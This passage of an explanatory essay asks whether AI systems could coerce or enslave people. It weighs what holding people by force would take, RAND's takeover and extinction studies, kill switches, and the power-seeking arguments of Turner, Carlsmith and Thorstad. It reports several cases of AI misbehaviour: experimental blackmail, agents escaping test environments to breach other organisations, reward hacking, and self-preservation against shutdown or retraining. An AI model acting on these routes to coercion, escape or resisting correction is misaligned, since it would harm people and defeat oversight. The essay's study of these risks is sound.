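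Most employees in the United States have no comparable right, because their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. California is a partial exception. Since 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to tell workers their quotas, and they may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet.

A right of review puts a check on the employer's power, as Pettit's theory requires. But it helps a driver whose account has been closed more than one whose fares are low, and it does little if the human reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. Andon Labs' staff read one case closely, with journalists watching, but a reviewer with hundreds of cases a day would probably read each one less closely.

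### Persuading people

Persuading people costs less than paying them and leaves no contract. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models, typically for about nine minutes, while it tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

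The models changed people's minds, and conversations were more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, opinions shifted by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Fitting the argument to the individual, which people tend to fear, added less than one point on average. The most successful instruction was to give the person plenty of facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting about 30% of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate. By Pettit's standard, a single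 conversation could contain both honest arguments, which are not interference, and deception, which is.

Effects in real elections look smaller, at least where voters have already heard the arguments. In a study published in Nature the same month, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in three countries. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

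None of this shows that a chatbot could talk people into working for it. Participants recorded their opinions by moving a slider on a screen, which takes almost no effort, and the researchers paid them to sit through the conversation. There is less evidence on whether chatbots change what people do, and it is less controlled. In a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude users sent messages that the chatbot had written for them, and some regretted it, but they had asked for the messages. A brief change of opinion is still useful to an AI that needs a signature, a password or a vote, because it may need the person's help only once.

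### Threats, confinement and the freedom to leave

Dismissal was the harshest thing Luna did, whereas a slaveholder punishes workers who disobey but does not let them go. Luna could only recommend that the work stop, and the employee who bought the snacks anyway was risking a job. The people at Andon Market had also applied for their jobs, so their work was not forced labour.

The jobs on RentAHuman come closer to involving a threat, although their terms do not contain one. If a worker sends proof of identity and then opens fraudulent accounts, the poster knows who committed the fraud and could threaten to expose them. AI models have resorted to blackmail in experiments, so this possibility is not far-fetched. The two studies of the site could not have detected such threats because they examined only the listings, not what happened after someone took a job.

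None of these systems confines its workers. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras, and a ride-hailing app tracks each driver's location, but neither can stop anyone from leaving. Surveillance helps a master find people who run away, but it is of little use without someone to bring them back.

The freedom to leave is less secure, because it depends on what workers would have if they refused the job or left it. A driver who borrowed money to buy a car may not be able to afford a week without the app, and cannot take five years of good ratings to a competitor. In some countries a migrant's visa depends on one employer, so quitting means leaving the country. Workers in this position are partly trapped, but by the lender, the employer or the state rather than by the software that manages them.

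So far, AI systems have had little need to trap workers. Jobs paying $25 on RentAHuman drew dozens of applicants, and Luna hired its staff by phone. These systems are limited by money, which belongs to the people and companies behind them, and neither Luna nor Mona has been good at earning it. An AI that ran out of money and still needed workers would have to find another way to keep them. It could easily keep the accounts for a debt like the one Wei Tang's workers owed, but it would still need a person to take the workers' passports.

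## What holding people by force would take

An AI that could neither pay people nor persuade them might try to force them to work. It would then face the same problem as every slaveholder: captives run away, band together and call for help. To hold them, a master has to do five things for as long as the slavery lasts:

1. Make threats that people believe.
2. Watch people.
3. Stop them from leaving.
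4. Prevent them from resisting together.
5. Keep outsiders from intervening.

As of December 2026, AI systems could do much of the watching if someone gave them access to the right records, and they could threaten people one at a time. They would need a great deal of human help to do the rest.

### From slave patrols to software

Slaveholders made their threats believable by carrying them out in public. In AD 61, after a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, a high official in Rome, the Senate ordered the execution of all 400 slaves in his household. A crowd tried to prevent it, and the emperor Nero had to line the route to the execution with soldiers.

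An AI might threaten to publish a secret, empty a bank account or cut off a town's electricity. Present systems can already write a blackmail message, but no AI is known to have held a town to ransom, so people would have little reason to believe such a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat also needs a promise, because victims must believe that the harm will stop if they obey. People might find it hard to tell whether an AI would keep that promise.

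Watching people is the task that suits software best. In the American South, overseers watched the fields, and slaves who left the plantation had to carry a written pass. Today, cameras, phones and bank cards record where people go and what they buy, and language models can read their messages. But many companies and governments hold these records, so an AI would have to get access from them or break in.

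Stopping people from leaving takes enforcement as well as records. From 1704, South Carolina organised patrols of white men who rode the roads, checked slaves' passes and whipped those who had none. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens of states without slavery to help catch runaways if officials asked. South Africa's pass laws restricted where Black people could live and work. They were not slavery, but they show how much policing such controls take. The police arrested or prosecuted people under them more than 17 million times between 1916 and the mid-1980s.

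An AI with the right access could freeze bank accounts, cancel tickets and lock electronic doors, and many people would probably stay where they were. But only a person or a robot can catch someone who leaves on foot. Today's systems are a long way from doing this by themselves.

Masters also worked hard to keep slaves from acting together. Plato and Aristotle both advised owners to mix slaves from different peoples. According to Seneca, the Roman Senate once considered making slaves wear distinctive clothing, until it realised that the slaves would then see how many they were. After a slave revolt in 1739, South Carolina restricted slaves' gatherings and banned them from using drums or learning to write.

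An AI that controlled a country's phone networks could block messages or imitate the leaders of a revolt. Models can already copy a person's voice and writing style well enough to fool others, though no AI controls a country's phone networks. People could still leave their phones at home and meet in person, as slaves did in the woods at night.

Keeping outsiders away may be the hardest task. In the *Republic*, Plato asks why a rich man with fifty slaves is not afraid of them, and answers that the whole city would come to his aid. If a god put the man, his family and his slaves in a desert where no free person could help him, he would be terrified and have to flatter his slaves and promise them freedom. American slaveholders had similar support. When the abolitionist John Brown seized a federal armoury in 1859 to start a slave revolt, US Marines captured him. A few years later the Union army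 advanced into the South, and hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to its lines.

An AI that tried to hold slaves today would be worse off than Plato's man in the desert, because the free people nearby would side with the slaves. Every data centre stands in a country with police and an army, which the AI would have to frighten, deceive or control.

Deception might work for a while. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely.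 The scenario assumed that spread, so the exercise is evidence about how governments might react, not about what AI can do. A master cannot stay hidden altogether, because captives have to know what it wants from them, though they might not have to know that it is an AI.

### Hume on why the few can rule the many

Human masters were often outnumbered too, and so were kings. The philosopher David Hume, in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising how easily a few people govern the many. He concluded that since "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despots. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". La Boétie had made a similar point about tyrants two centuries earlier.

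Hume distinguished several opinions that support a government. People may think that they benefit from it and that no other government they could easily set up would be better. They may think that their rulers have a right to power, often just because those rulers have long held it. They may also think that the existing division of property is rightful.

Hume argued that a tyrant's power cannot begin with fear, even if people obey him out of fear. His own strength "can reach but a small way", so nobody would fear him if he had no other hold on anyone. Any further power he has must rest on people's own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Each subject is afraid because he expects the guards and his neighbours to obey him.

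An AI without a body has no strength of its own, so Hume's argument applies to it even more strictly than to a tyrant. Its first followers would have to obey it for some reason other than fear of it. They might expect to be paid or think it had a right to give orders. The second belief is easier to produce than it sounds, because employees already follow instructions from software that their employer has authorized, and an AI that took over a minister's or chief executive's accounts could give orders in that person's name.

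An AI that controlled much of the news and most private messages could also make obedience look universal when it was not. Each person might then give in because everyone else seemed to have done so. Power that depends on this impression can disappear quickly. On 21 December 1989, part of a crowd in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech on live television. The army changed sides the next day, and he fled by helicopter.

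Hume assumed that guards are people, who have opinions. Forethought warns that robot soldiers could free a human ruler from needing human helpers, and they would do the same for an AI.

### Collaborators, vital systems and armed machines

An AI could try to get the force it lacks by recruiting people, controlling systems others depend on, or commanding machines.

Recruiting people needs the least new technology, because AI agents already hire and persuade them. Distant rulers have governed large populations through local helpers. The East India Company's directors, for example, sat in London, and in 1857 Indian soldiers outnumbered Europeans in the army in India by about five to one. That year, much of the company's Bengal army mutinied, and defeating the rebels took a long war. The British government then took over the company's role.

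An AI would depend on its helpers at least as much as the company did, and would have less to offer them. The company could pay pensions and put deserters on trial, but someone who helped an AI hold captives today would risk prison and could expect no protection from the AI. Splitting the work into small tasks could hide its purpose from someone making a delivery, but not from a guard, who can see that the captives want to leave.

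*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory to RAND's research, argues that an AI in control could order some people to act against the rest. It cites historical genocides as evidence that this takes little technology. These are apt, but in each case the organisers already had soldiers or militias who accepted their authority, so the examples show what an AI could do once it had control.

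The second route is to control something people cannot do without, such as electricity, water or payments, and threaten to cut it off. This suits an AI because it works from a distance. Criminals already extort money this way. In 2021, hackers locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down its pipeline and paid about $4.4 million. But a single payment is much easier to extort than years of work.

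Attacks of this kind are becoming cheaper. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of them. People were behind these attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

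AI agents have also broken into other organisations' systems without being asked to. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in the summer. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations. These incidents are better evidence about AI's own abilities than the NCSC's figures, because no human attacker was directing the agents. They still fall well short of coercion, as nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that the agents made demands or tried to keep control of the systems they had entered.

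Coercing a whole society would require much more. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers could not predict what their operations would do and had too few experts to carry them out on a large scale. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. Predicting an attack's effects is especially important for a master, who must be able to cut off one district and reconnect it when the people there obey.

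Each attack also shows defenders their weaknesses. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. A threat to do the same every week would be believable only if the attacker could find new ways in faster than engineers could close the old ones. AI speeds up both attack and defence. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless thinks that attackers will benefit more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure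 within two years.

Machines that can use force could catch a particular person and would not change sides out of sympathy. Neither of the other routes does both reliably. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only flying drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. The soldiers surrendered to the machines and walked to Ukrainian lines, where people took them prisoner. This shows that a machine can pose a believable threat to someone's life, but people were steering the drones and had built, charged and armed them. Robots cannot yet do all of that work. An AI could also lose its machines to another hacker, a danger Roman emperors did not face with their guards.

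An AI would probably combine these methods. For example, it could pay guards from bank accounts it controlled and use drones to reduce the number of guards it needed. Of the three, human collaborators are the most realistic source of physical force in 2026, but they are also the most able to refuse.

### Extinction needs different abilities

In 2025, a RAND team studied what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe them out. It examined whether an AI could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but did not consider whether one would try.

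The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not impossible. Detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of the people it could reach would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction. Enslaving people would require different things.

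| What extinction requires, according to RAND | What enslavement would require instead |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | A use for living people |
| Control over physical systems that could kill everyone, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants | Control over things people need every day, or over force that it can aim at particular people and call off |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions until it succeeds | Helpers who stay loyal after the captives know that they are captives |
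| The ability to carry on without people | People who can be made to maintain its machines |

Enslavement would be easier than extinction in one respect, shown in the last row. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed engineers to run its power stations would soon stop working. If it captured the engineers instead, it could survive by using them in place of the robots and automated factories it lacked, so it might be able to attempt enslavement earlier than extinction. But the engineers would have physical access to the power supply, and the AI could not kill them all as a punishment without destroying itself.

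An AI that wanted human workers could ignore people on remote islands and concentrate on cities, where most people live and depend on electricity and food deliveries. An AI trying to cause human extinction would have to find every isolated community, because it would fail if a few thousand people survived.

Enslavement is harder than extinction in other ways, because the AI would have to keep people under control every day rather than succeed once. It could use a virus or a warhead to make someone repair a transformer only if it could also hold the weapon back, and most of the weapons RAND considered are useless for that purpose. The study therefore does not show that enslavement is as difficult as extinction, or that an AI capable of one would be capable of the other.

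### Whether people could stop it

The usual objection is that people could switch the AI off. This objection seems especially strong against a machine that needs slaves. The Spectator argues that a mind that had to trick, bribe or frighten people "would be demonstrating its vulnerability", because they could still switch it off.

One reply is that unplugging a single machine may not stop an AI. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it could access. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, also argue that an AI could copy itself in this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are working on ways to stop an AI in an emergency, but that researchers do not know whether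 these would work on a system designed to evade them.

The strongest models, however, run on racks of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, so a copy could not be hidden on a home computer. It would need space in a data centre, where whoever pays the bills might notice it. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

People might also be unwilling to switch off a system they rely on, as Minsky warned in 1970. Conscious Entities' *The kill switch* (2016) gives the example of a computer that runs air traffic control. If someone pulled its plug, planes would be left in the air and nobody could guide them down by pencil and paper. The article suggests keeping simpler backup systems and making sure people can take over important functions by hand. This would also help against an AI master, because a threat to cut off the electricity is much weaker if engineers can restore the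 supply without the AI.

Officials may hesitate to shut down an AI even when they have an off switch. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares them to the people in charge of a rocket in the path of a hurricane. Moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the launch, so its managers kept hoping the forecast was wrong until it was too late to move it. Companies that would lose billions by shutting down a popular model have a similar reason to wait.

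If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might carry out alone:

- **Exploding nuclear weapons in space.** The electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics, but a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength tenfold. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might take them for the start of a war.
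- **Shutting down the internet.** The network has many alternative routes, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would disrupt services that people need to survive.
- **Releasing another AI to hunt the first.** This is speculative, and people might lose control of the hunter as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is reliable and that governments need to plan before a crisis. But he considers only an AI that is spread around the world and can function without human maintainers, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. An AI that depended on captives would be easier to stop, because some of them could cut the power themselves. Its best defence would be to threaten to harm other people if they did.

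Rival AI systems might also protect people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic that safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If those safeguards worked, they would also stop people who tried to use an obedient AI to seize power. But Chismon thinks autonomous AI defences are currently too immature to rely on.

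A rival can weaken a master's hold on slaves even if it keeps slaves itself. Spain kept slaves, but from 1693 it offered freedom to those who fled British colonies for Spanish Florida and became Catholics, which drew runaways from South Carolina. Rivals can also make agreements that strengthen a master's hold. In 1739, a community of escaped slaves in Jamaica made peace with the British after years of war and agreed to return future runaways. AI systems with different goals might make similar bargains at people's expense.

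Finally, holding humanity by force would mean holding more than eight billion people, though numbers alone seldom freed slaves. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, slaves outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one for decades before the revolt of 1791, which led to the independence of Haiti in 1804. Most other large slave revolts failed. An AI would also find it easier than human masters did to watch large numbers of people, because it could run more copies of itself.

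Physical force is harder to multiply. If one guard, human or machine, could hold a hundred people, holding everyone would take more than 80 million guards, about three times the number of soldiers in the world. Holding the 2,000 people who work at a large industrial site would take 20. Enslaving some people is therefore a far smaller task than enslaving humanity. It would require guards and a way to keep the police from arriving, but not a superintelligence.

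According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The summer's break-ins suggest that AI has made the most visible progress on gaining access, but an AI that can get into a power company's computers still cannot stop the company's engineers from walking out.

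## Why an AI might want power over people

An AI that could stop those engineers from leaving would still need a reason to do it. Most arguments that it would have one start from the idea that a system can do almost any job better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Hardly anyone expects developers to build a machine that values ruling people for its own sake.

### Means that serve almost any end

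An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would share several such goals, whatever they had been built to do. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, defining these goals as things that would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources and information. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. An AI that makes paperclips likewise has a reason to stop people from changing its goal,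 because it would make fewer paperclips if they did.

Nearly all of these are forms of "power to", the ability to get things done. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a complete argument for catastrophe on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the argument's steps as follows. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents affordably and will have strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, to the point that humanity loses all of its own. Carlsmith tries to avoid assuming that an AI mathematically maximises anything, so the argument does not depend on the single-minded machine of the paperclip example.

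### What Turner's theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It considers an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and earns a particular reward in each. The list of rewards represents the agent's goal. The paper examines which choices are best for most of the possible lists.

In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. It is so patient that only its final state matters. Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. There are six possible orders, each representing a different goal. Being off is worth the most in two of them, and one of the rooms is worth the most in the other four, so staying on is best for most of the goals. If the agent could settle in any of 99 rooms, staying on would be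 best for 99% of goals. None of these goals includes survival, but staying on is best for most of them because the agent can't reach any of the rooms once it is off.

The theorem generalises this by considering all the ways to shuffle any list of rewards among the states. Suppose the options that one choice opens up include a copy of another choice's options, in the same pattern but with different states. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, the choice with more options is best for at least as many of the shuffled lists as the other choice is. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled goals, in which the choice with more options always wins or ties. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better than walking straight into a ghost under most lists of rewards, although most of those lists are very different from the game's usual score.

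Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average over many goals, if it always acted in the best way. In symbols:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward that the best course of action from state s would bring, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If a very patient agent can either stay in its state for good or move for good to one other state, its power is about 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

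Seeking power in this sense is not always wise. In another of their examples, one route keeps three destinations open and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is best for two-thirds of goals. So it isn't true by definition that a rational agent seeks power.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see exactly which state it is in and always makes the best possible choice, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of perfect choices and extends the result to a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, those whose choices would shift towards different outcomes if someone changed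 a setting such as the reward.

### What the theorem leaves open

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it reveals much about real AI. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are often confused: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, out of concern for other people and the law. Counting the goals that power would serve supports the first claim, but the argument for catastrophe requires the third. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that even the first claim depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises the chance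 of becoming rich, but few people would call it a good way to get rich.

The shuffling is also open to objection because it counts goals the agent doesn't have. In the example with the two rooms, an agent for which being off is worth 3 points will switch itself off, even though four of the six shuffled goals would keep it on. Those four matter only if training could easily have given the agent one of them instead. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old woman, insult her, rob her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values favour something other than helping, but this doesn't show that a decent person is likely to hurt her. Turner and colleagues grant that developers usually try to choose good rewards, but answer that it may be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how much control developers have over what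 a system ends up pursuing, which the theorem doesn't address.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how one counts states. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either developers could make a dangerous AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same. The second is far more believable, and it means that counting states is a poor guide to how such an agent would react to being off.

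Carlsmith's argument could still hold without the theorem, because it also appeals to the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Developers have seen such attempts fail. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that misalignment can be trivial, as in a machine that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea.

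Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

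Random goals may not favour power at all. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that rational agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. The tendency to leave less to chance counts in favour of controlling people, because free people are hard to predict. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

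Tarsney defends a limited version of the original argument. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make them. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option makes the agent better at achieving any goal, as extra money roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept a small risk to get it.

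But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and comparing the power each option gives an agent may then not help predict what it will choose. The choice between trading with people and enslaving them is probably like this, because slaves cannot refuse orders but are less likely to volunteer good ideas. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument therefore fits the superintelligence that Sparrow fears better than the AI agents of 2026.

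### The step to power over people

Even if AI systems do seek power, Bales notes that this is only "power to", which an AI could gain without people losing theirs, much as a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth while patients gain health. "Power over" people requires someone who is subject to it, so anyone who argues that people must lose power because AI gains it is using "power" in two senses.

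Turner's theorem does not fill this gap. The agent in the example has no people around it, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, does include people. It divides the universe into regions, one of which people inhabit, and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in the human region, it will strip that region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses. Even if the agent cares somewhat, it will do so when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people treat coffee beans similarly. The model explains why an AI might take people's land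 and energy, but not why it would keep the people.

Bales suggests two ways to repair the argument. One is that people are useful. An AI that directs their work can get more done, so power over people can be a form of power to do things. Whether forced workers would produce more than it takes to hold them is a question for economics. The other is that free people are a threat, because they might switch the AI off or build a rival. Tarsney also mentions this motive, and says a superintelligence might secure its power by wiping people out or enslaving them.

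Enslaving people would be an odd way to deal with a threat from them, however, because they would be working near machines they could sabotage. Bales notes that an AI might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. It could ban large data centres and otherwise leave people alone. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent does not have to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI would not automatically have a reason to fear people who wanted to retrain it.

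How much power an AI would seek over people depends on the scope of its goal. Bales contrasts a system that gives advice on a single stock trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever. The first has little use for control over humanity, but the second might extract as much work from people as it could and treat even slight interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals this broad.

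A system might want power and also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such a system to states, which seek power but do not destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is less reassuring about slavery than about extinction, since many states that left their neighbours alive also took slaves from them.

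Even an AI that needed people and feared them might do better to trade with them than to use force. People could respond to force by fighting back with AI systems of their own or forming alliances with the AI's rivals. Bales observes that trade can discourage countries from fighting because war would interrupt it. Bales also cites research which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many others can raise it because losing any one partner matters less. This suggests that trade would do most to keep the peace in a world with only one advanced AI, though an AI without rivals would also have the least to fear from a fight.

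### Whether a machine needs a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, does not create that drive any more than horns do. The two seem linked because humans evolved as primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and so reproduce. Machines have no such history, so on this view they would have the drive only if someone built it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), asking why superintelligent robots would want to enslave their masters. He compares the worry to a fear that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they have surpassed eagles at flying.

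An AI could seek control without a human-like instinct for power, according to replies to researchers who object that machines need not have one. Russell's coffee robot avoids destruction only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were destroyed. Turner and colleagues wrote their paper partly to answer this objection, and in their model an agent avoids the off state because it can't reach other states from there.

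An AI could also develop something like an instinct without anyone designing it. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that people wrongly attribute human drives to machines, but points out that living things can survive without consciously wanting to. An AI that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of conquerors and masters, so they might imitate a human drive they did not evolve.

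The reply refutes the claim that machines would have no reason to seek control, but the objection still matters for slavery. An AI that wanted control only as a means would have no reason to hold people who were neither useful nor dangerous. If LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right about drives, machines would also lack the wish for prestige that led some slaveholders in Patterson's study to keep slaves who produced little.

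### Protecting people and keeping them

An AI's goal could also be about people themselves, rather than about their work, the threat they pose or the resources they own. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for free and soon take over all the work. They forbid any activity that might hurt someone, watch people constantly, and operate on the brains of those who resist, to make them happy. Their inventor, who had wanted to save people from war, cannot stop them.

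Williamson's humanoids take power over people because they follow their directive to prevent harm too well, not out of greed or as a step toward some unrelated goal. This motive is closer to what developers intend than making paperclips is, since developers do train AI systems to avoid harm. But a chatbot that refuses to give dangerous advice is far from a machine that locks people indoors. A machine can obey a rule against causing harm by doing nothing, whereas the humanoids have to prevent harm, which gives them something to do as long as anyone is alive. They also put safety above what people want.

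An AI might also keep people because it found them interesting or valued them. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity. He proposes that it might preserve other species as insurance, because certain qualities could disappear with them, especially if a machine could not reproduce human experience. He also proposes that it might err on the side of protecting beings that may be able to suffer. Van Belle has high confidence in both principles, but low confidence that an AI would favour humans for having created it.

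Van Belle acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, and he assumes that the machine has feelings and moral beliefs. The insurance principle could apply without either. Extinction is very hard to undo, so a system that tends to keep its options open has some reason not to wipe people out. But it would not need to keep many people alive, so this reason would not protect most of them.

Something like attachment could come from the way developers train AI. Thorstad mentions systems that are rewarded for the time people spend watching videos. A very powerful system with this goal would need viewers and would have a reason to stop them from looking away. A chatbot that pursued its users' approval would also need people. Unlike a paperclip maker, neither system could simply replace people with better machines, though it might accept an imitation, such as a program that registered as a viewer,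 just as the tomato-watering agent used a bucket that made dry tomatoes look watered.

### Slavery or containment

Containment here means restricting what people can do or where they can go, but not making use of them. The table shows how this distinction and the legal sense of slavery apply to each motive.

| Motive | What the AI needs from people | What the motive calls for | When it would end |
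|---|---|---|---|
| Getting work done | Their work | Slavery, if paying people or using machines is worse | When machines can do the work more cheaply |
| Removing a threat | That they cannot interfere | Containment or killing | When people are too weak to interfere |
| Taking land, energy and materials | Nothing | Driving people out or killing them | When the AI has enough, if it ever does |
| Protecting people | That they stay safe | Containment | Perhaps never |
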